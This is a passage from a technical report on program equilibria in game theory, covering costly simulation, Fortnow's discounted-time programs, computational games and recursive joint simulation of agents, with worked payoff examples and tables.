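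She can fix this by running the robot several times and refusing to lend if any run shows defection. When the robot almost always cooperates, each extra percentage point of defection gains Bob 0.8 if Alice lends and costs him 0.2 times the average number of runs she makes. She therefore needs to average four runs per loan, for example by making five runs 80 percent of the time. At a cost of 2 per run, she earns 12. This is less than she would earn by reading the probabilities from the code, but far more than she can earn without a commitment.

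### What makes the promise believable

Every version of this commitment tempts the player who makes it to break it. Once Bobble always cooperates, Alice would earn 25 instead of 19.17 if she secretly stopped testing. Von Stengel makes the same point about inspectors, who would stop inspecting if nothing bound them to continue.

Bobble must therefore be able to verify the rate. Suppose it can see afterwards whether Alice tested, but has no other way to check her promise. If she stops testing altogether, Bobble will find out quickly, since testing five times in six would lead her to skip three tests in a row only about once in 200 times. A small reduction is much harder to notice. Bobble would need to watch about 1,400 deals to tell a rate of 84 percent from one of 82 percent with reasonable confidence (worked here), and Alice would save $140 on each. But if Bobble suspected that the true rate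 was 82 percent, it would prefer to defect, because that would bring it 27 instead of 25.

In a program game, the opponent can verify the probability of a check by reading the code, but must not be able to tell whether a check will happen this time. If the program computes its random numbers from a formula in its own text, the opponent can compute the same numbers and predict the check. The draw must therefore come from a source the opponent can't predict, and happen no earlier than the opponent's own choice. Von Stengel's roulette wheel likewise turns at the same time as the inspectee decides.

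If Alice checked deals at a rate of 5/6 and Bobble could predict which ones, Bobble would average 45.8 and Alice would lose 1.7. A higher rate would leave fewer unchecked deals, but Bobble would still steal in every one of them.

The order of the commitments matters too. Alice's refusal rule influences Bob only if he hears about it before he builds the robot. If he has already delivered one that cooperates 84 percent of the time and can't change it, lending to it earns her 0.8 on average, and refusing would only lose her that profit. Both want to commit first, and the payoffs don't determine who will. A saver who deals with many robot owners has an advantage, since she can publish one rule for all of them.

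### When both programs pay

So far only one player has used costly simulation, and that player could commit before the other chose a program. In an ordinary program game, both players submit their programs at the same time. A player can write a program that checks its opponent, but is not committed to submitting it.

Two copies of Oesterheld's program stop being an equilibrium if simulation has any positive cost, because a player can avoid that cost by cooperating without simulating. The other player can then earn 4 by defecting. For example, if the program simulates with probability 0.9 and each run costs the player 0.1 regardless of what it computes, never simulating saves 0.09 per game on average.

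The players can instead settle into a mixture of three programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that checks. The example below was worked out for this report. Let d be the probability that the other player submits the defecting program, and s the probability that they submit the checking one.

An unconditional cooperator earns 3 unless it meets a defector, so it averages 3(1 − d). A defector earns 4 unless the other program defects too, which happens with probability d + 0.9s, so it averages 4 − 3d − 2.7s. The two averages are equal when s is 1/2.7, or about 37 percent.

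The checking program does better than the unconditional cooperator only against a defector, when it retaliates 90 percent of the time and gets 1 instead of 0. If d is the share of defectors, retaliation adds 0.9d to its average payoff and running opponents subtracts 0.09, so the two programs earn the same when d is 10 percent. Unconditional cooperators make up 53 percent and checking programs the other 37 percent, and all three programs earn 2.7.

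| Cost of a run (c) | Always cooperate | Always defect | Simulate with probability 0.9 | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62% | 1% | 37% | 2.97 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 10% | 37% | 2.70 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 2.10 |
| 0.6 | 3% | 60% | 37% | 1.20 |

The pattern is the same as in Alice's game. Counting all three programs, the chance that a player's opponent runs that player's program is 0.37 × 0.9, or exactly 1/3, which is the deterrence threshold for the prisoner's dilemma. A higher cost leaves that chance unchanged but increases defection. The mixture is no longer possible at costs above about 0.63. At any cost, it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, since a player who checks an opponent who is sure to defect earns 0.81 instead of 1.

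The result is worse if a player also has to pay for the runs nested inside the first one. When two checking programs meet, each pays for nine runs on average, at a total cost of 0.9. The share of checking programs stays at 37 percent, but the share of defectors rises to about 43 percent, and every program earns 1.7.

The mixture also depends on what other programs the players could submit. Suppose a program reads the opponent's text for free, cooperates with programs that check, and defects against those that always cooperate or always defect. Against the mixture at a cost of 0.1, this program earns about 3.33. A player would gain 0.63 by submitting it, so the mixture is no longer an equilibrium. A program that also cooperated with the unconditional cooperators would earn 2.8, which is still more than the equilibrium payoff.

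A program can detect unconditional cooperators without reading their code by running the opponent once with a program that always defects as the input. An unconditional cooperator will still cooperate, while a checking program will usually retaliate. A player who defects against opponents that cooperate in this test, and cooperates with the rest, earns about 3.07 after the simulation cost is subtracted. The three-program equilibrium therefore holds only if programs can't read each other's code and can't choose what the opponent faces in a simulation.

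If programs can recognise unconditional cooperators, a player has a reason to include the checks, because leaving them out becomes dangerous. But a program that can read its opponent's code for free hardly needs to run it. Tennenholtz's program, which compares the two texts, gives both players a payoff of 3 at no cost, provided they have agreed on the text.

Players who can only run each other's programs do better if one submits first and the other sees that program before replying. If the first program checks its opponent slightly more than a third of the time, the second player's best reply is to always cooperate. When each run subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, the first player earns about 2.97 and the second earns 3, compared with 2.7 for each in the mixture, so each would slightly rather go second. The first player still loses payoff by running the opponent when nobody defects. A program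 that does extra computation only after a deviation avoids this loss.

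## Discounting payoffs by computation time

To remove the temptation to skip time-consuming simulations, Fortnow designed a program that runs its opponent only if the opponent's text differs from the text it expects. When both players submit the expected text, neither simulates the other. A player who leaves out the check loses far more than it gains by saving the time. Fortnow circulated the model as a working paper in 2008 and published it at a conference in 2009.

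### A charge for every step

Tennenholtz banned loops, but Fortnow allows any program and discounts payoffs by running time. If a player's program takes t steps to choose a move, the player receives the game's payoff multiplied by δ^t, where the time discount δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never halts receives 0. If only one program halts, its player receives the best payoff its move could have earned, discounted for its running time.

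Each player's discount depends only on the number of steps their own program takes, because Fortnow doesn't want one player to suffer for the other's slow code. The game must have no negative payoffs, since discounting would shrink a loss and reward a losing player for stalling.

The idea came from a more general complaint about deadlines. *Discounted Time* (2008), a post on Fortnow's weblog Computational Complexity, points out that computer scientists usually treat a time limit as absolute, so that an answer after 60 minutes is a success and one after 61 minutes is a failure. In reality, a user's satisfaction falls gradually as the wait grows. With discounting, the payoff falls almost linearly with time at first and exponentially over long periods.

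Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so each step of computation reduces the payoff by about a trillionth. The table shows the effect on the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation.

| Steps taken | Share of the payoff lost | What remains of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 2.999997 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 2.97 |
| 100 billion | 9.5% | 2.71 |
| 1 trillion | 63% | 1.10 |
| 10 trillion | 99.995% | 0.0001 |

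On a computer that performs a trillion steps per second, ten billion steps take a hundredth of a second. In Fortnow's chess example, a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. A player would do better to resign at once than to search for more than about 4.6 trillion steps, even if the search were certain to find a winning line.

### What the programs do

Before submitting a program, each player draws a random string of n bits and writes it into the program's text. The two programs are mirror images of each other, apart from these strings. Each program receives both texts as input and then follows these steps:

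1. It compares the opponent's text with the agreed text, ignoring the random string.
2. If the texts differ, it runs the opponent's program on the same input that the opponent's program receives in the real game, and waits for a move.
3. It answers that move with whichever of its own moves gives the opponent the lowest payoff.
4. If the texts match, it reads the random string in the opponent's text and combines it with its own. A table in the program assigns an outcome of the game to every possible result, and the program plays its part of that outcome.

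The programs themselves cannot draw random numbers, so a run always reveals the exact move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can use a table that assigns mutual cooperation to every result. Suppose player 1 submits the agreed program. Player 2 then has these options:

| What player 2 submits | What player 1's program does | Player 2's payoff before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed program | Cooperates without a run | 3 |
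| A program that always defects | Runs it, then defects | 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | Runs it, then defects | 0 |
| A program that never halts | Runs it and never halts either | 0 |

Player 2 gains nothing here by switching to the program that always cooperates, although that switch broke the equilibrium between two copies of Oesterheld's program. The program that always cooperates leaves out the comparison, so its text is different, and player 1's program defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that cooperates. If the comparison takes 10,000 steps, skipping it would raise player 2's payoff by about 0.00000003, but player 1's defection would lower it by 3.

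Defecting at once earns 1, so the agreed program remains the better choice as long as 3δ^t is above 1. At Fortnow's δ, defecting would earn more only if the comparison took more than about 1.1 trillion steps. Simulation time doesn't affect this calculation, because neither program runs the other unless someone deviates. When each run subtracted 0.1 from the payoff, the mixture of three programs earned each player 2.70. Fortnow's programs earn almost exactly 3, even if each run would subtract 1.

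Simulation is unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting hurts the opponent most whatever the opponent does, so a program that defects when the opponent's code differs from its own, as Tennenholtz's does, deters deviation just as well. Simulation matters in games where the most harmful reply depends on the opponent's move.

### A shared lottery

The random strings let the players agree on a lottery over outcomes. In the battle of the sexes, for example, meeting at an event gives a payoff of 2 to the player who prefers it and 1 to the other. Each player can write one random bit into the program, and the table can assign both players to the first player's favourite event if the bits are equal and to the second player's if they differ.

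The two always meet, and each averages 1.5, compared with 2/3 when they randomise separately. Game theorists call this correlated play because one random result determines both moves. Tennenholtz's programs draw their random numbers separately, so they can't achieve it.

Neither player can rig the lottery. If the first player's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two bits match half the time whatever the second player writes. Fortnow took the technique from a model of commitment devices by Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet. Longer strings let the table approximate any probabilities. Ten bits give 1,024 possible results, so an outcome that should happen 60 percent of the time can be assigned 614 of them, or 59.96 percent.

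A player who instead submits a program that always goes to their own favourite event gets nothing, because the other program runs it, finds out where it is going and goes to the other event.

### Which outcomes the programs can sustain

Folk theorems show how wide a range of outcomes can be equilibria. Fortnow's covers two-player games with a finite number of moves and no negative payoffs. For any lottery over outcomes that gives each player at least a certain minimum payoff, and any ε above 0, there is a δ below 1 at which the program game has an equilibrium where each player's payoff is within ε of their average payoff from the lottery. The gap remains because the comparison takes a few steps and because strings of bits can only approximate some probabilities. The equilibrium itself is exact, so no player gains even slightly by deviating.

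Fortnow describes the floor as the pure minimax. For player 1, with moves a₁ and payoff u₁, against player 2, with moves a₂, it is

min over a₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, a₂).

Player 1's floor is the payoff from its best reply when player 2 chooses the single move that makes that reply worth the least. Fortnow's printed formulas swap the two players' payoffs, so taken literally, they give the wrong player's floor.

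The programs in the proof can push a deviator lower than this, because they choose the punishment after a run has revealed the deviator's move. If player 2 deviates, the most player 2 can get is

max over a₂ of min over a₁ of u₂(a₁, a₂).

A guessing game shows the difference. Each player picks heads or tails. Player 1 gets 2 if the choices match, player 2 gets 2 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Suppose player 2 deviates from an agreement.

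| How player 1 punishes | The most player 2 can get |
|---|---|
| Chooses one side in advance (the pure minimax) | 2 |
| Tosses a fair coin (Tennenholtz's floor) | 1 |
| Runs player 2's program, then matches its choice | 0 |

Fortnow claims to cover more outcomes than Tennenholtz, but this is true only with the floor in the last row. That floor depends on the ban on random draws inside programs. If player 2's program could toss a coin when it acts, player 1 could not predict the toss by running the program, and player 2 would again average 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three methods hold a deviator to 1.

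The theorem also requires what Fortnow calls a non-empty interior, meaning that each player has some outcome that pays more than the floor. The proof uses this condition to adjust the lottery slightly so that both players expect strictly more than a deviator would get. This step needs outcomes that pay both players more than their floors at once. If the payoffs always add up to 2 and each player's floor is 1, either player could get more than 1, but they could not both do so in the same outcome.

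### A player with nothing to lose

Fortnow gives an example in which the interior is empty and the programs fail:

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can always get 1 by playing up and can never get more. Suppose the players agree on a lottery that chooses (up, left) half the time and (down, right) the other half. Player 1 then averages 1 and player 2 averages 3.

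Player 1 does better by submitting a program that plays up immediately. Player 2's program finds that player 1's program has the wrong text and looks for a punishment, but player 1 gets 1 whether player 2 plays left or right. The new program skips the text comparison, so player 1's payoff is discounted less.

In any equilibrium close to the agreed payoffs, player 1's program would therefore have to move at once, without looking at player 2's text. It would also have to play up some of the time, because player 2 gets only 1 when player 1 plays down. Player 2 could then always play left, which earns 5 instead of 4 against up and still earns 1 against down. Player 1's best reply to left is up, so player 2 gets 5 and the agreement to give player 2 an average of 3 fails.

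Comparing the programs' texts takes little computation, but a player still needs an incentive to do it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who skips the comparison risks losing almost the whole payoff. In this game, the other player cannot lower player 1's payoff, so player 1 lacks that incentive.

### The largest-integer game

In another of Fortnow's examples, two players each name a whole number. The player with the higher number gets 100, and if the numbers are equal, each gets 50. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because whatever mixture of numbers one player uses, the other can name a number so large that it almost always wins. An equilibrium would therefore have to give both players close to 100, which is impossible. Tennenholtz's approach also fails, because a larger number beats any fixed number that a program names as a punishment.

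Simulation solves the problem. Each player submits a program that names 1 if the opponent's text is the agreed one, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher than that program's output. Both players get just under 50, and a deviator gets 0 because it is either outbid or runs forever. Fortnow says that similar programs support other ways of dividing the money.

### Agreeing on one exact text

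Fortnow's programs, like all rules that compare texts, are vulnerable to mismatches. Here a mismatch can leave both players worse off than mutual defection would. Suppose each player writes their own version and expects the other to use it. Both comparisons fail, so each program simulates the other. The simulated program also finds a mismatch and starts its own simulation, and so on without end. Neither program halts, so both players get 0, compared with 1 for mutual defection. The same happens if the players agree on everything except the lottery, for example because each wants their preferred event to have probability 3/4.

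This outcome depends on how a model treats programs that never halt. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting them as defecting, in which case two mismatched programs would each earn 1. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined and rule out programs that deliberately avoid halting.

A player might also limit how long the run can last. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that defects if the run hasn't finished after ten billion steps loses only 1 percent of its payoff and never gets stuck. But in the largest-integer game, a deviator could idle until the limit has passed, then name a number just above the program's fallback number and win 100, minus the discount for idling. The limit would have to be about 690 billion steps to make this worth less than 50.

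Carrying out the punishment can also hurt the punisher. In the battle of the sexes, a program that punishes a deviator by going to the other event leaves its own player with 0. If that player could choose after seeing the run, she would go to the deviator's favourite event and get 1, and the deviator would get 2 instead of the agreed average of 1.5. The threat works only because she has already submitted the program and can't change it. If one player could submit first and show the other a program that always goes to the first player's favourite event, the other's best reply would be to go there too.

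Fortnow considers only two players and leaves larger games as an open question.

### When players can't read each other's programs

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) kept the discount but removed the players' access to each other's code. It also allowed each player a different discount, which depends partly on hardware. Suppose two players are equally impatient and their payoffs halve every second. A player whose computer performs a million steps per second loses roughly a millionth of the payoff per step, and a player whose computer is a million times faster loses roughly a trillionth.

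Discounting gives the largest-integer game an equilibrium, but both players spend so much time producing huge numbers that their payoffs fall to 0. If the players can read and run each other's programs, each gets nearly 50, because the threat to name a larger number is enough and neither has to carry it out. If one player always has far more computing power, that player wins in some equilibria.

Unequal computer speeds would also make Fortnow's punishments more harmful to the punisher. A deviator with the faster machine could submit a program that idles for 100 million steps before it defects. The delay reduces the deviator's payoff by only 0.01 percent, but the player with the slower machine must simulate all those steps and loses nearly all of its payoff. The deviator still earns less than by cooperating, so the threat still deters deviation, but the deviator now controls how much the punisher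 loses.

The main example in the 2009 paper is the factoring game. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. The winner gets a payoff of 2 and the loser gets 1. Standard game theory predicts that Bob always wins, since he could eventually factor any number. In practice, Alice should win by choosing a number too large for anyone to factor.

In Fortnow and Santhanam's game, Alice writes a number and Bob tries to factor it. Alice loses a fraction λ of her payoff per step, and Bob loses a smaller fraction, λ^c, with c above 1. Before losing most of their payoffs, Alice can write a number with somewhat fewer than 1/λ binary digits, and Bob can take about (1/λ)^c steps to factor it. If λ is a millionth and c is 2, Alice loses roughly 5 percent of her payoff by writing a random number with about 50,000 binary digits. Bob can take about a trillion steps before he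 loses most of his, which is far too few to factor a number of that size with known methods.

Fortnow and Santhanam prove that the outcome depends on how hard factoring is. If there is a fast factoring method that almost always works, then for a large enough c Bob wins in every equilibrium. If factoring is hard on average, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends a random number and Bob gives up immediately. Another equilibrium, in which Alice sends the number 2 and Bob factors it, exists in both cases. But Alice moves first, so they expect her to steer the game towards the equilibrium she prefers.

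These results hold in the limit as the discount per step shrinks towards 0, and they compare each player's program only with other fixed programs. If Bob could write a new program for each value of λ, he could include a table of every number Alice might send and its factors. Looking up an answer takes little time, so Bob would always win. The table would be impossibly large, but the model discounts payoffs only for computation time, not for program length.

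Fortnow and Santhanam also prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists in any game with bounded, computable payoffs, even if the players have infinitely many moves to choose from. Discounting reduces the payoff from a very long computation to almost nothing, so a finite set of programs is enough to approximate the whole game. The result fails for unbounded payoffs. For instance, if a player who names the number i receives 2^i, it is always worth taking a little longer to name a larger number.

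### When computing costs leave no equilibrium

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, let the penalty on a player's payoff depend on anything about its program and input, including running time, memory use, program length and use of random numbers. They show that even a simple game can then have no Nash equilibrium.

In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays the same move has 1 deducted from its payoff, and a program that randomises has 2 deducted. Against any opponent, some single move does at least as well as any random choice before the deduction, so neither player would randomise in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could win by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. The same argument works for any extra deduction for randomising, however small.

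A charge on randomising isn't necessary. In a second version, the first 10,000 steps of any program carry no charge. A program that tosses fair coins can produce probabilities of a half, a quarter or an eighth, but never exactly a third within a fixed number of tosses. It could toss two coins, assign one move to each of three results and toss again after the fourth, but this might take more than 10,000 steps. Playing the exact equilibrium mixture therefore sometimes incurs a charge, while playing the best fixed move never does.

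The failure is mild in this version, because a program that stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock if it has not chosen by then comes so close to the right probabilities that an opponent could gain almost nothing. Players may not bother to change programs for such a small gain.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if the payoffs are computable, the players choose from a finite list of programs that don't randomise, and the computation used to pick one at random doesn't reduce their payoffs. Choosing a program is then an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The rest of the proof shows that a computer can produce the required probabilities.

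Fortnow's lottery depends on the same condition, because his players draw their random strings before they submit their programs, with no loss of payoff. Suppose that in the battle of the sexes using a random bit lowered a player's payoff by 0.01 and using a fixed bit did not. If the other player's bit is random, a fixed bit still gives an average of 1.5, so each player would rather use a fixed one. But once both bits are fixed, the player who always attends their less favoured event would switch to the other bit. The players could still agree to attend the same event every time, which needs no random bits.

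Players may also cooperate because planning to defect takes too much computation. Halpern and Pass consider a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, −3 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and −5 for cooperating alone. In standard theory, both players defect in every round. Against an opponent who plays tit for tat, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 2 more than cooperating throughout. But a program needs memory to count the rounds.

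Suppose payoffs shrink by 10 percent per round and the game lasts 20 rounds. Defecting in the last round is worth 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24, so deducting 0.25 from a player's payoff for using memory makes tit for tat a best reply to itself. Over 50 rounds, a deduction of just over 0.01 is enough. A program without memory could defect at random, but it couldn't confine its defections to the last round, and it would lose more from the retaliation than it gained. If only one player has a deduction for memory, that player uses tit for tat and the other defects in the last round.

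### Later models

Later work extends these ideas to games with several moves. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) treats each step of a computation as a move and looks for equilibria in which players behave sensibly even after something unexpected happens. Such equilibria don't always exist, since some of these games have no Nash equilibrium. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) studies a sequence of ever larger games without reducing payoffs for each step of computation. It allows only strategies that a computer can carry out in a time that grows moderately with the size of the game. Fortnow and Santhanam had criticised earlier models of this type because the modeller sets the limit on computation, while a player whose payoff falls with computation time decides for herself when to stop.

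*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) cites Fortnow's work but replaces programs with numbers. Each player chooses a number, and the player's probability of cooperating rises with that number plus γ times the opponent's number. The coupling γ measures how strongly a player responds to the opponent's number. Players can therefore respond to each other without matching a text exactly.

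They let each player adjust their number in small steps towards a higher payoff, starting from a point where both cooperate half the time. The players move towards cooperation if γ is above

(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

which is 1/3 for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In this game, a slight increase in a player's own probability of cooperating costs that player 1 per unit. It also raises the opponent's probability by γ times as much, which is worth 3 per unit, so cooperation pays when 3γ is above 1. Oesterheld's program must check at the same rate of 1/3 to deter defection, because both conditions compare the gain from defecting with what the opponent's response takes away. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for γ is 3/7.

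The threshold only determines the direction in which the players first move. A separate check is needed to tell whether they end up in an equilibrium, and the cooperative end point can fail it when the coupling is weaker. In simulations, neural networks that also learned how to respond to the opponent reached cooperation when their initial coupling was above the threshold, but not reliably when it started at zero. The model assumes that players can fully see each other's numbers, and it doesn't reduce payoffs for computation.

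## Joint simulations nested to a random depth

Fortnow's programs lose almost nothing by retaliating, but only if the players agree on an exact text beforehand. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, revised 2026) describes an approach that relies on the agents' behaviour instead. Before the players' agents act, they all watch the same simulation of themselves playing the same game, and each can respond to what the simulated agents did. An agent here is any decision-making system that a computer can run, from a short script to a large language model.

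### Why a single simulation changes nothing

Suppose two agents are about to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Before they choose, a computer runs copies of both agents in the same game and shows the result on a screen. The copies have no screen. The real agents could follow a rule such as "cooperate if the copies cooperated", which seems to give the copies a reason to cooperate.

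The rule fails because only the real agents have a screen. An agent that sees a screen knows that it is real and that nobody can respond to its move, so it earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the screen shows. The copies therefore can't influence the real game, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

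### Simulations inside simulations

An agent has a reason to cooperate if it can't tell whether it is real. Recursive joint simulation achieves this by giving the simulated agents a screen too. The continuation probability p is the chance that the device runs one more simulation before the agents must act. At every level, the procedure is the same:

1. With probability 1 − p, the device runs nothing, and the agents see an empty list.
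2. With probability p, the device runs the whole procedure again with copies of the same agents, and the agents see the list of moves that comes back.
3. Each agent chooses a move based on the list.
4. The device adds these moves to the end of the list and returns it to the level above.

The real agents' moves come last on the final list, and only those moves determine the payoffs. Suppose the device runs a simulation, runs another inside it, and then stops. The innermost agents see an empty list and move first. The agents one level up see one pair of moves, and the real agents see two pairs.

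Each agent knows how many simulations lie below it but not how many lie above. Whatever the length of its list, it is real with probability 1 − p, the chance that the device stops at each level. If that chance is 1 percent, an agent about to act is 99 percent likely to be simulated.

The agents care only about payoffs in the real game. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with the philosopher Adam Elga's thought experiment, in which the villain Dr. Evil has to fear torture inside a simulation. This threat would not influence an agent that is indifferent to simulated events, but such an agent still cares how its simulated move affects the real opponent.

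### The deepest simulation as round one

The main theorem is that, for any game and any p below 1, recursive joint simulation is equivalent to the same players repeating the game forever, with each round's payoff counting p times as much as the one before. Every choice of strategies gives the players the same average payoffs in both, so the two have the same Nash equilibria.

The first step of the proof is to show that the procedure is equivalent to a repeated game that stops after each round with probability 1 − p and in which only the final round determines the payoffs. The agents in the deepest simulation move first and have seen nothing, like players in round one. The agents one level up have seen one round, and the real agents move last, having seen every earlier round.

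The second step compares this with a game in which every round's payoffs count. If only the final round counts, round k has weight p^(k−1)(1 − p), the probability that it is the final one. If every round counts, its weight is p^(k−1), the probability that it takes place. Multiplying all payoffs in the second game by 1 − p puts the two games on the same scale and makes these weights equal. Finally, a chance p that the next round takes place affects average payoffs just as a discount factor of p would.

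Recursive joint simulation matches a repeated game only in average payoffs. A player who gets 0 in every tenth round of a repeated game loses a little each time, while the same player in recursive joint simulation risks getting 0 in the only game with real payoffs.

Kovarik and colleagues use the theorem to carry over the folk theorem for repeated games. If p is close enough to 1, any average payoffs that the players can jointly achieve are equilibrium payoffs, provided each player gets more than the floor in Tennenholtz's theorem. The result holds for any number of players, whereas Oesterheld's program can fail to halt with three players.

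### Retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both agents cooperate if the list is empty or shows only cooperation, and defect otherwise. Each then gets 3.

An agent that defects after seeing a clean list is real with probability 1 − p, in which case it gets 4. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and the agents at every level above see the defection and defect too, so the real agents get 1 each. Defecting therefore earns 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p on average, which is no better than the 3 from cooperating if p is at least 1/3. This threshold equals the lowest checking rate q that deters defection, because the chance of being in a simulation deters this agent in the same way that the risk of a check deters a program.

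The average number of nested runs is p/(1 − p). That is 0.5 at the threshold of 1/3 and 99 when p is 0.99.

The rule should count defections by either agent. If an agent punished only its opponent's defections, then after defecting alone in a simulation, it would have to cooperate at the next level with an opponent certain to retaliate. *MA3662 Lecture 14*, a set of university notes on repeated games, explains that this version of the rule is an equilibrium but calls for moves that a player wouldn't want to make after a defection. When either agent's defection triggers the punishment, both expect defection afterwards, so defecting is each one's best reply. The agents need no commitment to carry out the threat, whereas Alice had to bind herself to refuse a robot that still earned her a profit.

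The full list also lets programs deter defection with less simulation in some games. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program that copies the one move it sees must check two-thirds of the time to deter occasional defections. Under the rule above, p only has to be 1/2, because one defection at any level causes defection at every level above it. This lowers the average number of nested runs from 2 to 1.

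Both agents defecting whatever they see remains an equilibrium for any p. An agent that expects this gains nothing by cooperating in a simulation.

### When the simulations have a limit

The chance of a further simulation may change with depth. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever before each new simulation and eventually runs out of patience. Let p₀ be the chance of a first simulation, p₁ the chance of a second after the first, and so on. The rounds of the equivalent repeated game then have weights 1 − p₀, p₀(1 − p₁), p₀p₁(1 − p₂) and so on.

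A budget that caps the number of runs is a special case, as when the chance is 0.8 for each of the first three runs and 0 for a fourth.

| Simulations the agents see | Chance that these agents are the real ones | Weight of the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.512 |

The paper prints these four weights next to a sequence with four chances of 0.8. That sequence would allow a fifth round and give the weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.1024 and 0.4096.

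In the prisoner's dilemma, a known limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation. An agent that sees three simulations knows there can't be a fourth, so it must be real, and it defects. An agent that sees two is real with probability 0.2. If it isn't, the agents above it will see three simulations and defect whatever it does, so it loses nothing by defecting. The same reasoning applies to an agent that sees one simulation, and then to an agent that sees none. Every agent therefore defects, and the real ones get 1 each.

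The agents don't know how many simulations will run, but this uncertainty doesn't help them because they know the maximum. Always running the maximum of three would be no better, because only agents who see three simulations could then be real, and they would be playing the original game.

How much an agent can gain from the limit depends on how often the device reaches it. If both agents follow the retaliation rule at every level, the best deviation is to defect only at the top. In the example, this gains 0.512 on average. With a limit of 100 runs and a chance of 0.9 for each, the device reaches the top level about three times in 100,000, so the gain is about 0.00003. A perfectly rational agent would still take it, and cooperation would unravel from there. But an agent that ignored such small gains would cooperate. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) includes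 a result for finitely repeated games with players who accept slightly less than their best possible payoff.

Cooperation can unravel even if there is always some chance of another round. In an example from Benoît and Krishna, that chance starts close to 1 and falls towards 1/2 without reaching it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets −3. If a player who defects alone gets 5, both players get 0 in every equilibrium, however slowly the chance falls. If that player gets 4 instead, cooperation is possible when the chance falls slowly enough.

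The difference follows from the threshold formula, which requires the chance of another round to be at least 3/5 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. In the first case the chance eventually drops below the threshold and stays there, so the players defect in all later rounds, which leads them to defect in the earlier ones too. An overseer with a lever therefore needs another pull to remain likely enough at every level, and unpredictability alone doesn't ensure this.

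### Games in which a limited budget still helps

Some games have several Nash equilibria that a player values differently. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, repeating such a game a large enough finite number of times can bring average payoffs close to any that the folk theorem allows. This works because the players can choose between a good and a bad equilibrium in the last round, depending on what happened before.

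To see how this works with simulations, suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma can also walk out. If both walk out, both get 0. If only one does, that player gets 0 and the other gets −1. Mutual defection, which gives each player 1, is still an equilibrium, and both walking out is another.

Suppose the budget allows one simulation, which is run with probability 1/2. Agents who see no simulation cooperate. Agents who see one know that they are real, so they can't cooperate, but they can defect if both simulated agents cooperated and walk out otherwise. An agent who sees no simulation and cooperates gets 3 if it is real and 1 if it is simulated, for an average of 2. If it defects, it gets 4 or 0, which also averages 2. A probability of 1/2 is therefore just enough to support cooperation.

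With more runs in the budget, each with a chance of 1/2, the agents defect only when they have seen the maximum number.

| Most simulations allowed | Average number run | Payoff to each player | Payoff if neither can walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.94 | 1 |

For games with only one equilibrium, such as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, *Refundable Deposits* (2026) instead proposes a mechanism based on deposits. Its main result is that this mechanism can greatly enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes when the game is repeated a large but finite number of times.

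### Unfair agreements

Retaliation can also enforce unequal terms. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one agent must cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. If p is 0.99, this happens about 10.5 percent of the time. The first agent gets an average payoff of 2.69 and the second gets 3.10. If the first agent refuses, the second defects at every level above, so the first is better off complying.

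The terms can be much harsher for one agent. Suppose the first agent always cooperates and the second defects whenever the last digit of the number of simulations is between 0 and 5. The first agent then averages 1.16 and the second 3.61. The first would get 1 by refusing these terms, so this is also an equilibrium.

In other games, simulation may leave the players worse off. In the game with the option to walk out, each player's floor is 0, so the folk theorem allows equilibria in which both get less than the payoff of 1 from mutual defection.

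Kovarik and colleagues reply that using the device would be voluntary. A player has to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and is unlikely to do so without expecting to gain. Players who would otherwise reach some equilibrium of the original game should take part only if they all expect to do better than in that equilibrium.

This rules out results that leave a player worse off than before, provided the players know which equilibrium they will reach. The result can still be unfair, since the owner of the agent that averages 1.16 would agree to take part rather than get 1 from mutual defection. Agreeing to use the device also doesn't guarantee any gain, because the agents might still defect at every level.

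### Could an agent tell that it is in a simulation?

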